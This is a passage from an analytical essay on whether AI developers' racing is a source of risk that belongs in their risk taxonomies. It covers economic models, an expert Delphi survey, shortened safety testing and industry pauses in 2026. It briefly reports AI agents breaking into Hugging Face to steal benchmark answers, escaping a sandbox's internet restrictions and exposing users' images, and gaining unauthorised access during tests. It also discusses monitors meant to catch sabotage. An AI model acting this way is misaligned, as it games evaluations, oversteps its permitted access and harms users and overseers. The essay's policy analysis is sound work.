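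Gan gives two reasons why laboratories rush. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed creates, since a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' businesses. It is also competing for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first. If full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the prize contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. If it carries a 25% risk, the figure is 69%. These shares depend on which of the two reasons is removed first. Averaging over both orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

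Gan rightly calls these figures illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that competing laboratories would devote half their computing power to capability research. The exercise shows how strongly laboratories would have to value winning to behave that way, but it doesn't show that they do. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, or the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed.

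Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one company's restraint. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly in response, and how they respond depends on the prize. Devoting more computing power to safety also helps less than slowing down. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the risk would still be 53.6%. This follows partly from Gan's assumption that half of the normal learning about safety comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power.

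### When shared danger slows a race

Companies would also suffer in a catastrophe, so fear might restrain them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

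When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, restraint can be stable but all-out racing can't. Faster progress on safety and greater patience also favour restraint. On this account, firms can compete and still be cautious, even without government intervention.

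*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a worse potential catastrophe does not deter competitors, because the prospect of ruin affects them all equally and therefore cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a worse catastrophe does deter them, because a leader that pauses lowers the danger, and its rival can see the pause and respond.

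Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can't see each other's progress. If new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, the firm can secretly build a larger lead. Developers do keep powerful models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. Both firms may continue until disaster is certain if each takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, or if they have too little trust in each other's rationality. Faster detection usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can backfire at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

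This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in Armstrong's model learn about one another's capabilities before making a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. The later models are probably a better guide to real companies, which interact for years. They still assume that both firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. A company that thinks the risk is tiny will behave as firms do in a low-risk world, even if everyone else is frightened.

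People who argue against racing sometimes assume that it is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes it "a central assumption" that racing increases various risks. The assumption is reasonable, but citing it adds no evidence to what the models already provide.

### What 272 experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, using categories from a repository compiled at MIT. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers.

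The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and estimated the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years. They considered a business-as-usual future and one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
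|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | about 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score. The 95% confidence interval for its chance of catastrophe ran from 12.0% to 21.6%. That range shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but it is little help in judging whether the experts were right. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

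The category also covers an AI "race" among "state-like actors", so an expert thinking of China and the United States could have given it a high score without worrying much about competition between OpenAI and Google. The study does not show how much of the 16.6% reflects competition between companies.

Another problem is that the category's definition already contains the disputed claim. It describes competitors rapidly developing and deploying AI, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts estimated the harm from a race that increases risk, and were not asked separately whether racing does so. An expert who thought competition made products safer could have expressed that view only by giving a low severity score.

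The risks also overlap, so their percentages can't be added together. If a company rushes out a model that helps terrorists make a weapon, the deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities or weapons. A loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, which is a lower threshold than the word may suggest.

The experts' answers about mitigation are more encouraging. When they assumed "pragmatic" mitigation, their estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points, as much as for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the larger falls, including that some risks are easier to reduce and that high estimates have further to fall. The second explanation does not fit competitive dynamics very well, since that estimate started lower than the one for dangerous capabilities.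 The experts may have thought that fairly ordinary rules would do much to reduce competitive pressure. But each had to decide what counted as "pragmatic", and some may have imagined international agreements that others would have thought unrealistic.

Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise. When all of them chose their three most concerning risks, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices, which may mean that specialists in the subject worry about it more than the other experts do. The experts also thought that developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all of the 24 risks, and that governments, regulators and standards bodies shared this responsibility.

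### Releases brought forward and tests cut short

Some executives have said they would prefer to go more slowly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. By their own account, both men were racing. But executives who say this are also blaming others for their own company's speed, so their statements would be stronger evidence if the company's actions supported them.

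In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention with its R1 model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised, "we will pull up some releases", in a post reproduced in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). Because Altman himself publicly linked earlier releases to a rival, the post is very strong evidence about timing, but it does not mention testing. OpenAI could have released products earlier by leaving out features or moving staff from other projects, without dropping any safety checks.

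Google's Gemini 3 had a similar effect later that year. According to Fortune (2025), Altman declared a "Code Red" in an internal memo at the start of December and delayed other initiatives, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Sun (2025), citing The Verge, wrote that sources said OpenAI had moved the planned release of GPT-5.2 forward from later in the month to 9 December.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that week, but Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, denied that the code red had determined the date. She told reporters that it had helped with the release and that the company had been working on the model for many months (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could have spent months on the model and still launched it two weeks ahead of schedule, so the long preparation does little to show that the date was unchanged. Her direct denial is harder to weigh, because it came from a named executive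 with a reason to make it, while the claim that OpenAI changed the date came from anonymous sources. It is well established that OpenAI moved resources because of a rival, but only plausible that it changed the launch date for that reason.

The best-known report about testing came from the Financial Times in April 2025. Eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had received six months of testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one person testing the new o3 model called the change "reckless".

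The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning models, or training them further on specialised data, to see what a determined attacker might achieve. But it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Some tests also used intermediate versions of models that OpenAI then developed further. OpenAI replied that these versions were nearly identical to the finished ones and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

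TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports some on-the-record evidence from METR, which evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools around the model. METR expected that more effort would have revealed better performance. A hurried evaluator can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one. But METR also believed that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough to manage risk, so a longer test would not necessarily have made o3 safe.

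There is good evidence that some tests became much shorter. The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent those six months on safety research and revisions as well as testing. The role of competition is less certain, because the people who blamed it were anonymous, and a company with no rivals might still hurry to satisfy investors or earn money from an expensive model.

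A stronger test would compare how much time developers allowed for safety work before launches with and without an imminent rival release. Only the developers have the records to do this properly. All of these cases come from OpenAI, which attracts heavy press attention, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is elsewhere. None involves a particular accident or attack that has been traced to a missed test.

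### How competition could make AI safer

In many markets, competition improves safety. A business that uses AI loses money when a model leaks its data or deletes its files, and it can switch to another developer. A developer with a reliable model can win customers from a careless one, while a monopolist's customers would have to put up with the failures. Competition is likely to help most where customers notice a failure and are harmed by it.

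The argument that competition encourages safety is much weaker for the severe harms in developers' risk taxonomies. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and prevents $30 million of losses to customers, who are willing to pay for it. Suppose another safeguard costs the same and prevents an expected $500 million of harm from biological weapons, but only $1 million of that harm would fall on the developer's customers. They have little reason to pay for it, and may even prefer a rival whose model refuses fewer of their biology questions. Companies could therefore compete to sell the first safeguard and neglect the second, even though the second prevents far more harm.

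Liability could change this by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders, as Askell and colleagues argued about drug companies. It would work less well for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer that caused it. Dziuda and colleagues accept that causing "doom" would be bad for business, but doom would be just as bad for careful firms.

Rivals can also expose each other's failures, since they have the expertise to find flaws in a competitor's model and a commercial reason to publicise them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and Kaplan published detailed objections to OpenAI's proposed limits based on perplexity within days. If there were only one developer, far fewer people could do this work. But rivals usually lack access to the internal models that now worry developers most, so they can't test them. Companies may also keep quiet about a problem they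 share, for fear of inviting regulation of the whole industry.

A remedy for racing could create other dangers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes help, but Saeri and colleagues' experts rated the concentration of power almost as severe as competitive dynamics and thought it harder to mitigate. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established firms' profits. A rule that slowed every developer equally would not reduce their number, but it could still disadvantage newcomers.

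Speed could reduce risk in some circumstances. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on competition between states from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether the greatest danger comes from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI exists. If it comes from that period, getting through it quickly might be safer. Gan's model allows for a similar possibility. If danger came only from having advanced models in use and did not grow with their capability, slower development would prolong exposure to it. Gan's main results instead assume that danger rises with capability and that time allows safety research to catch up. This is the more natural assumption for a technology whose developers say they do not yet know how to control its most advanced forms.

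The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that competitive pressure does not always outweigh caution, although OpenAI paused in September only after an agent had escaped from its sandbox.

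## Why do developers assign competitive conduct to governance, and does the argument hold?

A developer could accept that racing is dangerous but leave it out of its risk taxonomy because it considers competition a problem for governance. Google DeepMind makes this argument most explicitly, and OpenAI and Anthropic rely on parts of it when they explain why governments must act. The argument is a good reason not to expect one company to end a race, but a much weaker reason for a company to omit its own conduct from its taxonomy.

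### The developers' case

Google DeepMind's taxonomy is a research plan, so Shah and colleagues group risks by countermeasure. Engineers can restrict a malicious user's access or improve a misaligned AI's training, but they would not know what to build to counter racing between developers.

Structural risks also have little in common. Shah and colleagues write that each often needs a "bespoke" approach, and that many call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create by itself. Slowing a whole industry might take a treaty, inspectors and an exemption from competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Shah and colleagues still think their technical work will help, because if engineers learn to train models towards any chosen target, regulators will have something specific to require.

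Another danger is that if the most careful developer slows down alone, less careful rivals may take the lead, and the world will get powerful AI from them instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls building AI too fast "reckless" but warns that not building it could leave it to authoritarian powers. In his second essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A company that believes this can, without contradicting itself, call racing dangerous, keep up its own pace and ask governments to slow everyone down.

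### Delay is a countermeasure

A taxonomy that sorts risks by countermeasure can still include a developer's haste. Shah and colleagues also put mistakes by AI systems outside their paper's scope, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe ones. But they list four remedies for mistakes: making the AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, using software that checks its actions, and deploying it in stages. Two of these, avoiding extreme stakes and deploying in stages, are decisions about release that a developer can make without a treaty.

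More time is a remedy for haste that fits Google DeepMind's scheme. Two more months of tests might expose a gap in an AI system's knowledge, a misaligned model or a loophole that a hacker could use. Few countermeasures help with so many kinds of harm, which is a reason to give haste its own entry.

An entry for haste would add something to Google DeepMind's list, though the company could argue that staged deployment already covers it. The list includes that safeguard but not the pressure to skip it. Uber's self-driving car had an emergency brake, but engineers switched it off, and the danger came from their reasons for doing so.

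The argument also suits a research plan better than it suits documents such as safety frameworks and risk reports. Executives use those documents to decide whether to train or release a model, and the date of either step is one of the few things they can change on their own.

### Contributing to a problem without being able to solve it

Developers have good evidence that they can't solve the problem alone, but not that they don't contribute to it. They can still examine their own contribution, just as the skipper of one fishing boat can weigh the boat's catch even though he can't save a collapsing cod stock. Officials who want to set a quota will need that figure from every boat.

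A developer can name its own racing as a source of risk, give it a category and try to estimate its effect without anyone's cooperation or a new institution. It needs other companies only for part of the remedy. Amodei named this risk in November, when he wrote that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He called this a real tension that Anthropic had tried to navigate for six years.

Handing a problem to governments makes disclosure more important, because developers hold most of the relevant information. In a comment that appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argues that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions about the pace of AI unless they know about frontier training, internal use and the speed of progress. A regulator studying the causes of a race would find nothing in Google DeepMind's taxonomy about any company's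 launch dates.

The claim that structural risks need new institutions is partly right, but companies can start some of these institutions themselves. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

Governments can also act with the powers they already have. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The withdrawal lasted twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives export controls as the legal basis. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. Blocking the sale of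 a finished model doesn't limit how fast a company trains the next one, so the developers are probably right that controlling the pace of training would need new rules and people to check compliance.

### How three racing developers can each pass the test

Google DeepMind counts a harm as structural only if changing one party's behaviour would not have prevented it. When several developers race, the resulting harm can meet this condition even though all of them contribute to it, because no single developer could have prevented it by changing its own behaviour.

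Suppose there are three developers, A, B and C. The numbers in this example are invented. If none of them races, the first dangerous model will arrive in 36 months. Each developer that races brings that date forward by 8 months, because it attracts investment and discovers methods that others copy. Researchers need 24 months to build monitors that can catch the model's attempts at sabotage. If the model arrives before the monitors are ready, there is a disaster.

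| Developers racing | Model arrives | Monitors ready in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Month 12 | No |
| Two | Month 20 | No |
| One | Month 28 | Yes |
| None | Month 36 | Yes |

Suppose all three companies race. If just one of them had held back, the model would have arrived in month 20, still before the monitors. The disaster therefore counts as structural, and each company can truthfully say that its own restraint would not have prevented it. But together they brought the model forward by 24 months, and any two of them could have prevented the disaster by holding back.

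Asking only whether each developer could have prevented the disaster by itself leaves nobody responsible, because the answer is "no" for all three. The Shapley value, a measure from economics, is a better way to divide responsibility. The calculation covers every order in which the three developers could start racing, and assigns the disaster in each order to the developer that turns a safe situation into a fatal one. That is always the second to start. Each developer comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each is responsible for a third of the disaster.

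It is an error to treat a test for sorting harms as a finding that no company contributed to them. Google DeepMind does not make this error. It writes only that "no single agent is at fault" in a structural harm, so several agents could still be at fault.

The test also assumes that we know exactly how long the monitors will take. Suppose instead that they are equally likely to take any time from 12 to 36 months. With three developers racing, the model arrives in month 12 and the monitors are certain to be late. With two racing, it arrives in month 20, and the chance that the monitors take longer than that is 16/24, or 67%. With one racing, the chance is 33%, and with none it is zero. Each developer that holds back cuts the chance of disaster by 33 percentage points, however many others are racing.

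In hindsight, A's restraint would have prevented the disaster only if the monitors had needed between 12 and 20 months. But a company assesses risk in advance, when it can't know how long the monitors will need. At that point, A can remove a third of the danger by itself, even though the disaster may later look like one that A could not have stopped.

This assumes that B and C carry on as before. If each responds to A's restraint by bringing the model forward another 4 months, it arrives in month 12 again and A has achieved nothing. If each brings it forward by 5 months, A has made matters worse. Restraint is futile in this example only if rivals speed up, because the 8-month delay remains if they merely refuse to slow down.

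One important exception is the case where A was the most careful of the three. If A loses the lead to B, the world gets 8 more months to prepare, but for a model from a less careful company. Whether that is an improvement depends on how useful the extra time is and how much more careful A was. A company that appeals to its own carefulness should therefore give evidence of it, and could sensibly start by including competitive conduct in its risk taxonomy.

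### What developers have asked governments to do

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted slowing down to be an option in case AI that automates AI research advances faster than people can understand or control it, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

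akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. By 2 August the number was 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. An early count that Mowshowitz reproduces, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of employees who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind division. He noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

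Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Meta was divided. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

The signatories came close to treating racing as a source of risk. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This accurately describes a collective action problem, but it presents each company as subject to the pressure and not as a cause of it. The pressure on OpenAI comes largely from what Anthropic and Google are doing, and OpenAI puts the same kind of pressure on them.

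Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the statement clause by clause. He objected to the opening, where the signatories write that AI could make the world dramatically better but this is not guaranteed. He argued that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether it had a small or a very large chance of killing everyone on it. He also wanted the signatories to say plainly that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. But he called the request itself "pretty decent" and thought the statement was progress. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought the organisers would have lost many signatures if they had included the word "stop".

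Other objections appear in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair criticism of Amodei, who runs one of the companies, but not of the hundreds of signatories who don't run one. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. That is a good objection to a slowdown by American companies alone, but the signatories had asked for an international effort, presumably for the same reason. They did not explain how to persuade China to join.

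Six weeks later, OpenAI published a longer set of requests, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). In it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed mandatory national safety rules, more state laws, and voluntary industry standards with compatible international ones. The national rules would cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He also asked governments to develop common measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

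The more immediate proposals were narrower. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. Two concern the independent organisations that assess or audit AI, one protects young people who use companion chatbots, and one requires suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. They may all be good laws, but none would limit how fast a developer trains or releases its models.

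The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman's November essay on shared limits names no government overseer. A company that assigns competitive conduct to governance ought to explain who will govern it.

Amodei's November proposals come closer to regulating competitive conduct. He wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and pacing the frontier. The last two would apply to scaling itself. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had earlier criticized him for wanting transparency laws first and binding rules later, although he thought powerful AI was only a year or two away. California did not pass its transparency law until September 2025, almost three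 years after ChatGPT appeared. The November proposals partly answer that criticism, but Congress still has to pass them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make serious harm more likely. But he objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, particularly under a plan from the head of the company that is winning the race. This is an argument for governance in which developers supply evidence and others set the rules.

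These requests also weaken the developers' case for leaving racing out of their taxonomies. If Amodei can describe the danger of excessive speed precisely enough to propose a law against it, Anthropic can also include it in a list of risks.

### What happened when developers held back in 2026

Developers restrained themselves several times in 2026, which allows a rough test of the claim that restraint by one company is futile.

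| Decision | Trigger | Cost to the developer | Visible reaction of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About two months without general sales of such a model | OpenAI keeps developing comparable abilities |
| August: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | "Great cost and delays" | Anthropic maintains that it doesn't need to pause |
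| August: Anthropic discloses Model 2 and has no plan to release it | No safety trigger, by its own account | None apparent | None |
| 20 September to 1 October: OpenAI pauses its most capable models | An agent gets around internet restrictions | A "real competitive cost", in OpenAI's words | None |
| 30 November: Anthropic delays a pretraining run by at least six weeks | No incident; Anthropic wants time for safety work | Its next model slips to January | OpenAI proposes shared limits the same day |

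Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 should not count as restraint. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. A company that uses a model this way is still scaling, so in the three-developer example Anthropic would still be racing.

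Mythos Preview is a better case, although Anthropic held it back from the public only briefly. On 7 April the company revealed that the model could find and exploit flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. The LessWrong post *AI 172 the first fable* reported that by June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards. Rivals also kept advancing, and according to Nolan, US officials restricted GPT-5.6 that summer because its capabilities resembled those that had alarmed them in Anthropic's models.

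Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave the selected organisations time to repair their software before the general public had a model like it. Those repairs last whatever OpenAI does next. The restriction would have been futile as a way to keep such abilities out of the world, but some restraint works without rivals' cooperation, and the futility argument does not apply to it.

OpenAI's pauses are a more direct test because they slowed training. After its models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored some of the work under tighter controls. When it announced the two-week pause on 18 August, many jobs were still on hold until security improved. Its new monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running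 the monitored models.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it kept to the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It held to this position afterwards, saying that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop. That may have been true, in which case Anthropic had no obvious reason to copy OpenAI's fixes. But Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them internet access.

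The September pause was shorter but broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models. During training, an agent working on a search task had found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. This exposed users' images, according to *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article also mentions other incidents involving unauthorised access to government websites.

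Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to the same standards, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). They complained about this uncertainty but did not say that a rival had used the eleven days to overtake them. A "real competitive cost" could mean lost customers, a later launch or only that everyone else kept working.

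Whatever OpenAI lost by pausing, it remained at the frontier. By the end of November, according to 凤凰网, Astra had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Two pauses in two months did not take OpenAI out of the race or deprive it of influence over safety, as developers often fear will happen if they act alone.

A pause can even help a company compete for talent. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had already lost several senior people, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says that other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates tell them this.

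Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and thinks its effects are very strong. If he is right, one developer's restraint can make its rivals more careful, so Anthropic can't consistently claim this influence and also say that acting alone is futile. Anthropic could reply that rivals will copy practices that require little sacrifice but not a pause that requires a large one. That is plausible, but then whether acting alone is futile depends on the practice, and a company would have to argue that it is futile in each case.

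The pauses are still weak evidence against the claim that pausing is futile. Each lasted two weeks or less, although OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Rivals plan large training runs well in advance and could hardly have rearranged them in that time. OpenAI was also dealing with emergencies, so continuing might have harmed it more than stopping. A year-long pause by a company whose systems were working well could have very different effects.

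It is also unclear whether restraint spread from one company to another. On 12 September, less than a month after Anthropic had said it had no need to pause, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to Parekh, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. This could be the beginning of the mutual restraint that is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model when danger is high. But all the companies had seen the same rapid progress and security incidents, so they might have reached similar views independently. Companies can also agree in public without changing what they do. OpenAI stopped training eight days later because of an escaped agent, and Anthropic did not delay a training run until the end of November.

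The November delay is the most informative case, because it followed no incident and the other companies had time to respond. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work. OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits about five hours later, though a proposal does not amount to slowing down. If a rival brings forward a training run or a launch while Anthropic waits, the futility argument will gain its first good example. If rivals keep to their schedules, Anthropic will have lost some of its lead but gained some time for safety research.

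## Is the omission self-serving?

A developer benefits from leaving its own haste off a list of risks, whether or not the omission is deliberate. If it lists criminals who abuse its models, models that don't follow instructions and a society that adapts too slowly, it can offer a remedy for each, such as filters, better training or public education, without slowing down. Readers may conclude that building faster adds no risk as long as the filters improve at the same pace.

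People who call the omission self-serving claim that it makes the company look less responsible for the risks than it is. Usually they also claim that the company left out its own conduct for this reason. The published lists are evidence of the effect but poor evidence of the motive, because an engineer with a narrow brief and an executive with something to hide could write the same list.

The charge of self-interest is easy to overstate, because a developer that lists misalignment is admitting that its own engineers may build a faulty product. The lists leave out a narrower category of risk, executives' decisions about when to train, when to release and how fast to scale.

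### Critics of the race and critics of the lists

Many critics attack racing itself without discussing how companies classify risks. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said of the companies, "It's their fault that we have the race condition", in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He argued that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, accused Anthropic and others of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

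The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) goes further. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, but concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If the inference is right, Anthropic is racing by choice, and listing racing as a risk would mean listing its own strategy.

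Developers accept much of this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions, Axios notes. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead. The usual defence is that no company can stop alone. Jared Kaplan told Fortune (2026) that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors continued. In reply to Tegmark, Anthropic can also point to its support for SB 53, California's transparency law. But *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that the company opposed SB 1047, a much stronger California bill, in 2024.

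Other critics object to how people describe the risks. Krueger's complaint that the word "accident" absolves the people who build AI comes close to the charge that the omission is self-serving, though it was aimed at the whole field. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objects that the risk section of Anthropic's share prospectus counts harms only as they might become costs to the company. Chakravorti is troubled by the omission of victims, such as a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content, not by the omission of launch dates.

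Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its prospectus, and in the passive voice. In the passage that Lansing reproduces, "concerns have been raised" that advanced AI could pose such risks "if not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards". The sentence doesn't identify who develops the AI, so an investor could read it without noticing that the company selling the shares is one of the developers.

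### Five explanations

Self-interest can be stretched to explain almost anything. Lansing calls it good PR for Anthropic to be loudly aware of safety risks, but if the company had kept quiet, critics would have accused it of concealing them. The self-interest explanation, like the four main alternative explanations, is useful only if it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | What we find |
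|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Developers name rivals' racing more readily than their own, and admit their own where it costs little | Mostly true, with some important exceptions |
| Technical teams write the lists | Racing is missing from engineers' documents but not from executives' | True, but frameworks also contain clauses about rivals |
| Admissions create legal exposure | Developers are silent where a statement could hurt them in court, and open where the law punishes silence | Partly true |
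| Laws define risk by model | Developers adopted their categories after the laws | False for the main documents |
| Conduct is hard to measure | Developers also omit other risks that are hard to measure | False for the general lists, partly true for the frameworks |

The division of labour inside companies explains Google DeepMind's taxonomy, a technical research plan, quite well. It also fits OpenAI, whose executives and chief scientist discuss racing in essays. It explains safety frameworks less well. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals already goes beyond engineering, and it could have covered OpenAI too.

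Legal definitions came too late to be the original cause. Anthropic organised its policy around model capabilities in September 2023, two years before California passed its transparency law. The laws may still help keep the categories as they are. A company that has to report on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control has little reason to add another category voluntarily, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly to satisfy such requirements.

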